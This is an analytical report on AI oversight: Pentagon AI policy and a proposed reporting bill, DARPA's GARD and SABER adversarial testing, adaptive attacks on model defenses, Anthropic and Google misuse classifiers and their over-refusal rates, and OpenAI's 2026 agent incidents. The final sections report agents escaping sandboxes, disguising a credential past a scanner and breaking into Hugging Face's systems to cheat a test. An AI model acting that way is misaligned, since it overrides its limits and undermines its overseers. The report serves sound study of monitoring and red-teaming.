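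Meanwhile, the department's leaders were pressing for speed. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review of the department's "Responsible AI" program by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, describes a strategy that Hegseth issued that January. The strategy called for an "AI first" force on a wartime footing and set new timelines for development. It also redefined Responsible AI, the department's name for making AI systems safe and trustworthy, to mean using models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. In June 2026, President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*.

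The department's AI office leads the Responsible AI program. The office reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when it was moved under the under secretary for research and engineering. The audit found the program understaffed. It had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan were unfinished in April, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). A council meant to resolve Responsible AI problems across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told the auditors that other work had taken priority, including guidance on generative AI.

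The department reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026, or 126 for each of the three staff. That ratio somewhat overstates the problem, because the military services and agencies are responsible for carrying out the program in their own projects. But it is hard to tell whether they have enough qualified people either. GAO had earlier recommended a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce, and that recommendation was still open in September 2025.

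This weakens the case for fielding systems sooner and relying on monitoring to find the remaining faults, since that approach needs people to read the data and order new tests. It does not show that a particular weapon or model is unsafe.

### The Pentagon as a customer

The department buys its most capable language models from companies that also sell them to the public. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies in 2025. It then announced GenAI.mil, a generative AI tool for millions of service members, civilian employees and contractors. In May 2026, eight companies agreed to put their AI products on the department's classified networks "for lawful operational use". Anthropic was not among them. It has been in dispute with the department since early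 2026 over limits on using its Claude models for some kinds of surveillance and warfare.

A usage policy defines what a developer's monitors look for, so a customer that rejects the policy has to decide for itself what counts as misuse. On a classified network, the developer may also be unable to see how people use the model. The department would then have to run the monitor, review its alarms and decide when to halt a task. Neither 2025 guidebook explains how to do that for a language model.

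A bill by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would address part of this problem by making the developers report more. The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026 would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more with the department, which would include the 2025 contracts if their maximum value counts. The secretary of defense would have 180 days to write the regulations. Under the bill, as Vincent describes it, companies would have to report:

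| What the company reports | Deadline |
|---|---|
| National security incidents, such as theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) | 72 hours after discovery |
| Material vulnerabilities in a model, or worrying behavior by it | Seven days after discovering that the issue is material |
| Confirmation that earlier information is still accurate and complete | At least every 90 days |

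Companies would also have to disclose who can access the weights, as well as past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or took unprompted autonomous actions. The directive's monitoring rules contain nothing as specific about a system's own misbehavior.

The two incident deadlines start at different points. A company must report a theft within 72 hours of finding it, but the seven-day deadline for reporting worrying behavior starts only once the company knows the behavior is material. If an investigation took a month to establish that, the report would be delayed by a month. The regulations could limit this delay by setting a deadline for deciding whether behavior is material, or by requiring a preliminary notice.

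Reports on this schedule could help the department stop using a faulty model or warn other users, but they would arrive far too late to block an agent's action. They would also depend on what the company's own monitoring had caught. A developer whose monitoring covered little activity might have little to report, and its record would then look better than that of a competitor with more thorough monitoring. The bill was still a proposal when Vincent reported on it on October 8, 2026.

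## How the military tests AI against adversaries

Directive 3000.09 requires the military to test autonomous weapons against realistic enemy action before fielding them. The Pentagon has had few ways to do this for the learned software in such weapons, and two DARPA programs have tried to provide them. Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), which began in 2019, funded defenses for machine learning and tools to evaluate those defenses. Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), which began in 2025, is assembling a red team to attack AI-enabled vehicles and drones in field exercises.

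### GARD: scoring a defense

The standard example of the threat is an altered stop sign. A human driver still recognizes it, but a self-driving car's software read one such sign as a 45 mph speed limit, according to DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019). DARPA's GARD program covered attacks on a system's inputs, like this one, and "poisoning", in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data.

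DARPA's 2019 program solicitation, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, excluded data theft, ordinary cybersecurity and random noise. It excluded noise because an attacker can reliably produce inputs that noise would almost never produce, so a network that handles a million noisy images correctly may still fail on one that an opponent designed.

GARD's scenarios gave the attacker one of three levels of access. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its learned parameters. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. A blind attacker can't submit inputs or see outputs, and knows little about the system. DARPA thought researchers had neglected blind attacks, which matter because they work even when the only defense is hiding the model.

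A contractor built the testbed and its library of attacks, and a government evaluator devised the scenarios and ran the evaluations. They scored each defense from four measurements of the model's accuracy:

- N, with no attack
- P, under attack with no defense
- B, under attack with an existing defense
- M, under attack with the new defense

The two main scores were

share of lost accuracy restored = (M − P)/(N − P), and improvement over the existing defense = (M − P)/(B − P).

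Suppose the four values are 90%, 10%, 30% and 70%. The new defense restores 60 of the 80 points lost, so its first score is 0.75. It restores three times as much as the existing defense, so its second score is 3. DARPA's final targets were above 0.95 for the first score and, for the second, above 3 for images and above 100 for sound and video. A defense can hardly restore more accuracy than the attack removed, so a ratio of 100 is possible only if the existing defense restores 1% or less of the lost accuracy. Whether a new defense met the second target therefore depended as much on the existing defense's performance as on its own.

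Both scores also depend on the attack. If a tester redesigned the attack to suit the new defense and M fell to 20%, the first score would drop from 0.75 to 0.125, although the defense had not changed. GARD's rules did not prevent this problem, because the program relied on published attacks and treated inventing new ones as out of scope. The testbed team added attacks as they appeared and adapted them to the scenarios, for example by applying a digital image change to a physical object instead, but this is different from adapting an attack to a particular defense.

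GARD also accepted detection as part of a defense. A system that detected an attack could shut off further input, which amounts to a monitor with a fallback.

Most of what GARD made public is meant to help others run their own tests. DARPA (2021) announced the release of Armory, the testbed; the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defenses; and a dataset for studying physical patches that fool object detectors. Google contributed "test dummies", which are defenses with known flaws that researchers can practice finding. The program's web page, DARPA's *GARD*, lists these tools but does not report scores against the targets. Bruce Draper, who managed the program, did not expect any defense to last. In the Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems*, he described a game of cat and mouse in which shared tools would help developers install each new defense quickly.

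### Letting the attacker adapt

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one the attacker builds after the defense is complete, using knowledge of how it works. If the developer changes the defense, the testers have to attack the new version. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls tests against non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility", because existing attacks were designed to beat earlier defenses and may fail against a new one for superficial reasons.

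The 3/n rule shows how a fixed test can mislead. Suppose a defense stops all 1,000 attacks in a test set. If those were a random sample of what attackers will try, each new attempt would have less than about a 0.3% chance of success, with 95% confidence. That sounds safe. But if the true chance is 0.3%, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts will succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.997^1,000 ≈ 95%.

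The attacker can then repeat whatever worked, so the success rate may approach 100% until someone notices. An attacker who learns from each failure will need fewer attempts. Limiting attempts helps, because the chance of a success in ten attempts is about 3%. An AI company can suspend a suspicious account, although its owner may open another. But an enemy who has captured a drone can experiment on it indefinitely.

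In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 defenses, mostly for image classifiers, that had appeared at leading conferences. Almost all the developers had already tried adaptive attacks, which had been rare three years earlier, but Tramèr and colleagues still got past all 13 defenses. Developers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without redesigning it for their own.

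Language models have the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defenses, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also ran a contest with more than 500 people. The contestants succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed set of attacks succeeded in none.

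These defenses may still stop a casual attacker, since Nasr and colleagues deliberately tested them against an attacker with plenty of computing power. But the original near-zero figures could not support a claim about determined attackers. An adaptive test can't prove that no attack exists either, since testers eventually run out of time. Its result means more if they report how much effort they spent, which SABER includes in its score.

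### SABER: attacking the whole system

Army Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, SABER's manager, told prospective contractors that red-teaming of AI under operational conditions did not exist. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) listed tools, procedures, a testing ground, and guidelines for certifying AI red teams as missing. The Pentagon had an established sequence for testing cybersecurity, in which testers first look for weaknesses with the developer and later attack the system as an enemy would. SABER is meant to create an equivalent for AI.

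The threat is broader than GARD's. An attacker may alter the surroundings, exploit the model's weaknesses, break into computers or interfere with sensors electronically, and may combine these methods. The attack has to work through the AI, so taking over a vehicle's steering directly doesn't count.

Field conditions can also make attacks harder. DARPA's solicitation *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) notes that most laboratory studies gave the attacker full knowledge of the model and perfect control of its input. Glare, weather or a change of viewing angle can spoil an attack outdoors. DARPA therefore treats the laboratory results as an upper limit on what attacks can do, and wants to know how close a real opponent could come to that limit.

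In DARPA's SABER program, a government red team plays the adversary. Contractors develop its tools, and other research teams supply the systems it attacks. The red team receives no passwords, model weights or ready-made ways into those systems. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the exercises will vary how much the team knows, from white-box access to "hidden-box", so that DARPA can measure how much this knowledge helps the team.

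The first exercise pits the red team against an autonomous ground vehicle, which the team tries to slow down. In the second, it tries to make drones fail their missions. Each exercise lasts nine months, with week-long experiments in months one, three, six and nine. The first experiment uses only existing tools and sets the baseline. The score is

red-team effectiveness = 1/(a·P + b·T + c·C).

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights a, b and c add up to 1. The target is a 40% increase over the baseline by month nine.

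Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. At baseline the vehicle keeps 80% of its speed, and time and cost are both 0.6, so the score is 1/0.7, or 1.43. If the team later cuts the vehicle to 40% of its speed at the same time and cost, the score is 1/0.5, or 2.0, and the team has met its target. The team would also score 2.0 if the vehicle still kept 80% of its speed but time and cost both fell to 0.2. The second result is important to a planner because cheap, quick attacks are likely to be common. But the vehicle's operator could not tell from the combined score alone how much an attack could slow the vehicle.

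Repeated experiments in DARPA's SABER program let the red team learn from its failures and adapt. DARPA will give the defenders feedback, but improving their systems is outside the program's scope, and there is no back-and-forth between the sides during the exercises. SABER can therefore find weaknesses in a system as it stands, but it doesn't measure how quickly the developer could fix them.

SABER's public record consists of plans and contracts. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) records a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems in February 2026. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract for work that includes physical attacks. If the program's 24 months began in February, the first exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027. Participants in the exercises need secret clearances, and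 DARPA must approve any publication. This secrecy keeps the findings from enemies, but it also means other developers will learn less from SABER than they did from GARD.

### Why independent testers matter

Developers who test their own defenses have reason to want the attacks to fail. They are also likely to try the attacks they designed against and miss the ones they overlooked during design. The 13 defenses from 2020 illustrate this even if every developer tested in good faith. GARD addressed the conflict of interest by barring any organization that won a contract to build defenses from also building the testbed.

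A second team can also help estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and another finds 15, including 10 that the first team also found. If the teams work independently and all flaws are equally easy to find, the estimated total is 20 × 15/10 = 30. The teams have found 25 different flaws, so about five remain. If they had used the same methods and shared 14 findings, the estimate would be about 21, and they would already have found nearly all of them. The system would seem to have almost no flaws left only because both teams had searched in the same places.

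Frontier developers already use outsiders to test their systems. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) dates OpenAI's use of external red teams to 2022. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that in October 2026 Gray Swan offered $300,000 in prizes for ways to defeat the safeguards of leading companies' models. Outside testers have also found gaps in a leading developer's monitoring of its agents, according to the evaluation group METR (2026).

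Independent red teams are of little use without skill and access. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that the US government send red teams to frontier companies, but notes that experts in breaking into networks usually know little about attacking models, and vice versa. It suggests running separate exercises for each group. SABER puts both kinds of expert on one team, which is harder to organize but can find attacks that start with a network intrusion and end with a corrupted model.

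### Three kinds of opponent

GARD and SABER both assume an outsider who deceives the system. Language model developers also have to consider a user who misuses the system and a system that acts against its monitor.

| Opponent | What the opponent controls | Military example | Language-model example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive outsider | Part of what the system sees or reads | An enemy places a decoy in front of a drone | A web page contains hostile instructions for any agent that reads it |
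| Misusing user | The requests | An operator orders an unlawful attack | A customer asks for help with a weapon |
| Hostile system | Its own actions and their timing | A drone's software works against its own side (hypothetical) | A coding agent sabotages the program it is writing |

A monitor needs different evidence to detect a hijacked agent, a misusing user, and a hostile AI system. If a user asks an agent to summarize a web page and the agent starts emailing files to a stranger, the monitor can detect that the action doesn't fit the request. This comparison doesn't help when the request itself is the problem, so developers also need misuse filters that assess what the user is trying to do. If the system is hostile, the monitor can't rely on the system's account of its actions and needs records that the system can't change.

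Military runtime assurance developed mainly to handle faults, such as a pilot blacking out or a badly trained neural network taxiing an aircraft. A test pilot who deliberately tried to break the X-62A's limits came closer to acting as an adaptive opponent. Some safety filters offer guarantees that hold for any controller, as long as it can't tamper with the filter.

Military red-teaming, including the attacks on fielded systems that the Pentagon's guidebook recommends, mainly concerns outsiders who try to deceive the system. The armed forces know who their operators are, so they handle misuse mostly through training, orders and discipline. An AI company may serve millions of people it knows almost nothing about. SABER excludes language models and focuses on software that interprets sensor data, so its results will provide little direct evidence about users who misuse AI or about hostile agents.

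The hostile system is the least familiar of these opponents, but developers already need to prepare for it. METR (2026) noted in January that AI models already monitor other models at AI companies, and that future systems may be capable of sabotage, including tampering with their own evaluations. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR judged that agents inside AI companies plausibly already had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission.

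Developers should report results for each opponent separately. If a monitor misses 1% of 900 attacks by outsiders and 40% of 100 attacks by a hostile agent, its pooled miss rate is 4.9%, which hides how often it misses the agent's attacks.

Evaluators who test a monitor against a hostile agent face a problem that GARD and SABER did not. They usually use a model instructed to attack as a stand-in for the hostile agent, and that model could attack badly on purpose to make the monitor look strong. Human attackers or a different model can provide a check on its effort, though both may be less capable than the model the monitor will have to watch.

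## Filters that screen conversations for misuse

Anthropic and Google DeepMind use classifiers, models that sort text into harmful and harmless, to screen live conversations for users who want help with weapons or cyberattacks. A classifier can stop an answer before the user sees it, which makes it the closest counterpart in frontier AI to an aircraft's inline safety filter. But no instrument measures how dangerous a sentence is, so a classifier has to learn from examples, and its developers can only estimate how often it errs.

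### Anthropic's starting point

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with two filters, one that checked the user's prompt and one that checked the answer as the model wrote it. Anthropic trained both on artificial conversations generated from a "constitution", a written description of permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic could revise the constitution and generate new training data when a new threat appeared.

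According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of live traffic, which limited its practical use. At that rate, a service with 100 million requests a day would refuse 380,000 of them, most of them probably harmless.

Checking the prompt and the answer separately could also miss harmful answers that look harmless without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic tried an "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt, then keeps checking the answer against it as the model writes. It was more robust than the older pair of filters but cost 50% more to run, so they looked for a cheaper way to screen most of the traffic.

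### How a probe works

As a language model processes each token, every layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. These carry information about the text, including whether it concerns something dangerous. A probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score z, which it converts into a probability of harm:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

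A probe adds little computation because it uses activations that the model has to compute anyway. For Google's Gemma 3 27B model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, or 21,000 times as many.

Training a probe to work during an answer raises two difficulties. A single odd token can produce a high score, so the team averaged scores over 16 tokens in training. The training labels also apply to whole conversations, although a harmful conversation may open with an innocent chemistry question. A probe trained in the usual way would learn to give such openings high scores. The team therefore gave most weight in training to the parts of a conversation where the probe's harm score is highest, so that the probe can still give an innocent opening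 a low score.

The best probe had a miss rate of about 1.4% on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. A separate classifier made from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better. Those attackers had not been trying to beat the probe, so its miss rate may not hold against attackers who are.

Unlike the F-16's monitor, a probe depends on the system it watches. A new model has different activations, so its developer has to train and test a new probe before relying on it.

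### What two stages cost

In Anthropic's production design, the probe scores every exchange. If the score crosses a threshold, a larger classifier, also made from Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange. The final score combines the two:

z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier).

Suppose the probe's score is 2, which means an 88% probability of harm, and the classifier's is −4, which means less than 2%. The combined score is −0.7, or 33%, so the answer continues if the threshold for refusing is 50%. With the probe alone, the system would have refused. Anthropic compares this step to passing a request to a manager. The developer can make the probe oversensitive because a false alarm at the first stage only leads to a second check.

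If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share e of the traffic, the average cost is

c₁ + e·c₂.

Cunningham and colleagues also tried a small language model as the first stage. It used about a third as much compute as the second stage (c₂) and passed on about 10% of traffic, so average compute was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times c₂. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, so the average falls to about 0.055 times c₂, roughly an eighth as much. Better screening by the small model could not have matched this, because the system would still have used 0.33 times c₂ even if the small model had passed on no traffic.

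The team measured the probe design's cost at 3.5% of the older two-filter system's, which agrees with this calculation. If the older system still added 23% to the cost of running the model, the new one would add about 0.8%.

### Refusals and red-team results

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, with the cost of the older system set at 100:

| Design | Computing cost | Live traffic refused | High-risk flaws found | Red-team attempts |
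|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer filters | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The refusal rate for the probe design comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, which the system scored in the background. The rate includes correct refusals, so false refusals made up at most 0.05% of traffic.

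The drop in the refusal rate from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05% overstates what the new design contributed, because Anthropic's later version of the old design had a rate of only 0.073%. The probe design also refused slightly more than the design with two classifiers. A developer can get almost any refusal rate by moving the threshold, so the rate is informative only alongside the miss rate.

To find attacks that the filters missed, Anthropic offered bounties to people who could get the model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted as harmfully detailed if it scored at least half as high as the answer of a model without safeguards. An attack counted as a high-risk flaw if it got such answers to more than five of the questions. In about 1,700 hours, the testers found one high-risk flaw in the probe design, and no attack that got harmfully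 detailed answers to all eight questions.

These testers could adapt their attacks to the filter, but one flaw is too few for a precise comparison. At the old system's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 flaws on average, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. At the two-classifier design's rate, that chance would be nearly 50%. The results therefore don't establish that the probe design is the most robust of the four. They suggest, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below about one flaw per 42,000 attempts. That bound assumes the attempts are independent, but testers learn from one another and from their failures.

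A bounty program can also miss jailbreaks that more determined attackers find. Experts working outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier design, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. A universal jailbreak is a method that works on most questions in a field.

### Google DeepMind's filter for cyberattacks

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar two-stage system at Google DeepMind. The system screens prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from one middle layer, and does not check the answers. Such requests are hard to detect because they can look much like a defender's requests, or even like ordinary programming.

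The team trained its probes on short attacks, attacks spread over several turns, and harmless prompts, including some that resemble attacks. It tested the probes on separate data that also included long prompts, known jailbreaks and automated attacks. Long prompts were the main problem, because probes trained only on short prompts did badly on them and training on long ones would have cost over ten times as much.

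An invented example shows one reason. Suppose a prompt contains 20 harmful tokens that score 5 each, and every other token scores −1. If the prompt is 100 tokens long, the average score is +0.2, and a probe with a threshold of zero flags it. If it is 10,000 tokens long, the average is about −0.99, and the probe misses the harmful part. Kramár and colleagues instead use the highest-scoring token, or the highest average over a short window such as ten tokens. The highest token score is 5 in both prompts. But a long harmless prompt gives the probe more chances to raise a false alarm.

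Their system passes prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores, and sends only the uncertain ones to a larger model, here Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier. When it sent 8% of prompts to Flash, its error rate was lower than the probe's or Flash's alone, though the margins of error were wide. Another setting did better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, which by the formula above means it sent Flash about 2% of prompts. This error rate gives false alarms the most weight, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean few misses.

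Google used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt.

### Broader filters on stronger models

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters that covered far more than weapons. They flagged requests about cybersecurity, most requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic chose to release the model quickly even if this made the filters too broad. The filters triggered in just under 5% of sessions.

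That figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05% of traffic refused in the January paper, because a session can contain many exchanges. If each exchange had an independent 0.05% chance of being flagged, about 1% of 20-exchange sessions would contain at least one flag. Broader topics and more cautious thresholds could explain the rest of the difference.

Anthropic's external bounty program found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in over 1,000 hours, and the model complied with none of an outside partner's single harmful requests about cyberattacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief test. Such results are hard to compare between companies because, as Anthropic notes, developers have no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is.

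False alarms were spread unevenly, which the average of 5% does not show. According to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that the filter triggered at the start of nearly every session, including one where the only input was "hello!".

Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic reduced blocks on biology by about 85% but continued to bar work such as virology and toxicology. This made the model more useful to researchers, but the number of blocks alone is not enough to tell whether the filter also began to miss more harmful requests. Anthropic points out that harmful and legitimate requests are often hard to tell apart in biology, since research into a treatment can require making the dangerous compound that causes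 the disease.

Anthropic also varied the filters by model. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe screens every request to Claude Opus 5, and a second model judges what the probe flags, including material from files, search results and connected tools. Cybersecurity requests trigger this filter less often on Opus 5 than on Fable 5. Biology questions do not trigger it, because Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous in that field.

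### What happens after a flag

The simplest fallback is to refuse before the model answers. This prevents the user from getting anything dangerous, but a false alarm leaves a legitimate user without an answer.

A filter that can stop an answer midway can use evidence that appears only in the answer. A vague question may lead to a harmless explanation or to dangerous instructions, and the filter can check which one the model is writing. But the user may keep any text that appeared before the filter stopped the answer. A developer can reduce that risk by holding back each batch of text until the filter has checked it, though this makes the answer appear more slowly.

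Anthropic hands requests flagged in Fable 5 to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 also has a setting that refuses these requests instead. A handoff resembles the Simplex design because the task continues. It is safe only if the weaker model cannot give dangerous help or has its own filters to block it. A handoff also makes a cautious threshold more tolerable, because someone whose harmless question is flagged still gets an answer.

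The substitution has to be visible, or users will mistake the weaker model's answers for the stronger one's. Anthropic initially hid one set of Fable 5's safeguards, which restricted work on building frontier language models. It later apologized and made them visible, Fortune (2026) reported. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several outside organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

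Restricting an account is slower but can use evidence from many conversations. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests. It expects some jailbreaks will always exist, and aims to make them require enough time and resources that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

Repeated flags are weaker evidence of misuse than they seem, because false alarms cluster on certain kinds of work. Suppose a company suspends any account with three flags in a month. A typical user who sends 200 requests, each with a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, has about a 1 in 6,500 chance of suspension. A toxicologist who sends the same number of requests, each with a 2% chance of a false alarm, has about a 76% chance. The company should therefore look at what the person was asking before it suspends the account.

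### When refusing does harm

For a dangerous question, a refusal is a safe state, because someone who asks how to make a nerve agent and gets no answer knows no more than before. The model can refuse at any moment before it answers, whereas an F-16 can recover only while it has enough altitude.

If harm is already under way, withholding an answer lets it continue, as holding fire does when a real missile is approaching a Patriot battery. A doctor may need to know how an unfamiliar poison acts, or a hospital may need to know how malware is spreading through its network. A strict filter for toxicology or malware can block either question because poisoners and hackers might ask the same things. An answer cut off partway could be worse than none if the reader has already started to follow it.

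Refusal rates don't distinguish these cases from minor annoyances. At 100 million requests a day, a 0.05% rate means 50,000 refusals. If one in 1,000 of those requests were legitimate and urgent, 50 people a day would lose help when they needed it. Developers would have to sample refused requests to estimate the actual number.

Checking users in advance is one remedy. Anthropic warns that its filters may interrupt malware analysis, and invites security professionals to apply for verified access to its most capable models. This works for people who expect to need such help, but a hospital under attack cannot wait for the developer to review an application. For people without that access, handing the conversation to a weaker model is usually better than refusing, provided the weaker model is capable enough to help. If the developer refuses, it can at least direct the user to a poison center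 or an emergency response team.

### Anthropic's release pause

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The pause delayed some model launches. Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

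The same essay announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this delay was meant to improve alignment and protect the model's weights from theft. The release pause is a clearer case of a monitor's quality limiting deployment, because Anthropic already had models it could otherwise have released.

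A filter that is good enough for one model may be inadequate for a model that can do more harm. Suppose people make 1,000 serious attempts a year to misuse a model, and the filter misses 1% of them, so ten succeed. If a new model makes each success ten times as damaging, the filter would have to miss only 0.1% to keep the expected harm the same. This assumes the number of attempts stays constant, although a more useful model would probably attract more. The aviation standard F3269 likewise demands more of a monitor when more harm is at stake.

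Lowering the threshold would reduce misses without a better filter, but it would also increase false alarms. Anthropic accepted that tradeoff when it released Fable 5 in June, then dealt with complaints all summer. In November it chose to pause general release instead, though it could still supply vetted customers. It had already done this with the launch described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), offering the same model to the public with stricter safeguards and to approved users with looser ones.

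Amodei's statement about the pause gives no target for misses or false alarms, so outsiders cannot tell how far the classifiers fell short or when they will be good enough. Anthropic also decides for itself when to end the pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would require testing and auditing, and Anthropic has given outside evaluators access similar to its employees'. Published limits on the miss rate under adaptive attack and on false refusals would give those evaluators a definite standard to check the classifiers against.

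## OpenAI's internal agents in 2026

In 2026, agents that OpenAI used internally broke rules to complete legitimate tasks. This is a different problem from the one misuse filters address, which is users who want a model's help in doing harm. In one episode, OpenAI was monitoring the agent, noticed the behavior and paused access. In the other, agents broke into another company's systems while running in a part of OpenAI that its agent monitoring hardly covered.

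### A model that kept trying

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a long-standing conjecture in geometry. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and let staff use it on a limited scale under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model often looked for a way around the limits of its sandbox, the closed environment in which an agent runs, whereas earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they reached those limits.

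In one test, the model worked on a public contest to find a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then submitted its results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential to fetch other systems' private solutions. The model disguised the credential to get it past the scanner and told the user it had done so.

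OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not revealed this behavior. The company paused access and turned the failures it had seen into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions, and built a monitor that reads the whole session instead of checking each action separately. If the agent seems to be getting around a limit, the monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who can resume it after a false alarm.

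Reading the whole session helps because weak evidence adds up. Suppose 1 session in 10,000 involves an attempt to get around a limit, and a certain kind of odd step is 1.5 times as likely in those sessions as in ordinary ones. After one odd step, the chance of an attempt is about 1 in 6,700. After 20 such steps, if each is independent evidence, the odds are 1.5^20, or about 3,300, times higher than at the start, and the chance is about 25%.

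OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than before, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. One miss was a command that would have killed every program the agent had permission to stop on its machine. It did no damage only because it timed out before running, so the low rating partly reflects luck.

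OpenAI acknowledges that it could not reconstruct the original conditions exactly and that the model does not misbehave in the same way on every replay. The replays also included only misbehavior that somebody had already noticed, so they can't show how well the monitor detects other kinds.

OpenAI then restored limited access, and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention since. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, praised the pause but objected that the fix mostly caught the model's attempts to get around its limits instead of removing its motive to try. A Simplex monitor is supposed to work whatever the controller attempts, but that depends on a proof, and OpenAI's monitor doesn't have one. Without a proof, the number of successful circumventions is roughly the number of attempts times the monitor's miss rate, so halving the attempts helps as much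 as halving the miss rate.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that it had deliberately run the test without its deployment safeguards, to measure the models' full ability. The agents ran in a sandbox without direct internet access. They escaped and broke into some of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, for help in cheating on the test.

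Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside a shared internal service. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between July 7 and 13, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

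OpenAI's security tools raised alarms well before the attack:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network | Staff traced the activity to the test and decided not to stop it |
| July 5 | The shared service had failed, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | Staff took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on July 7 |
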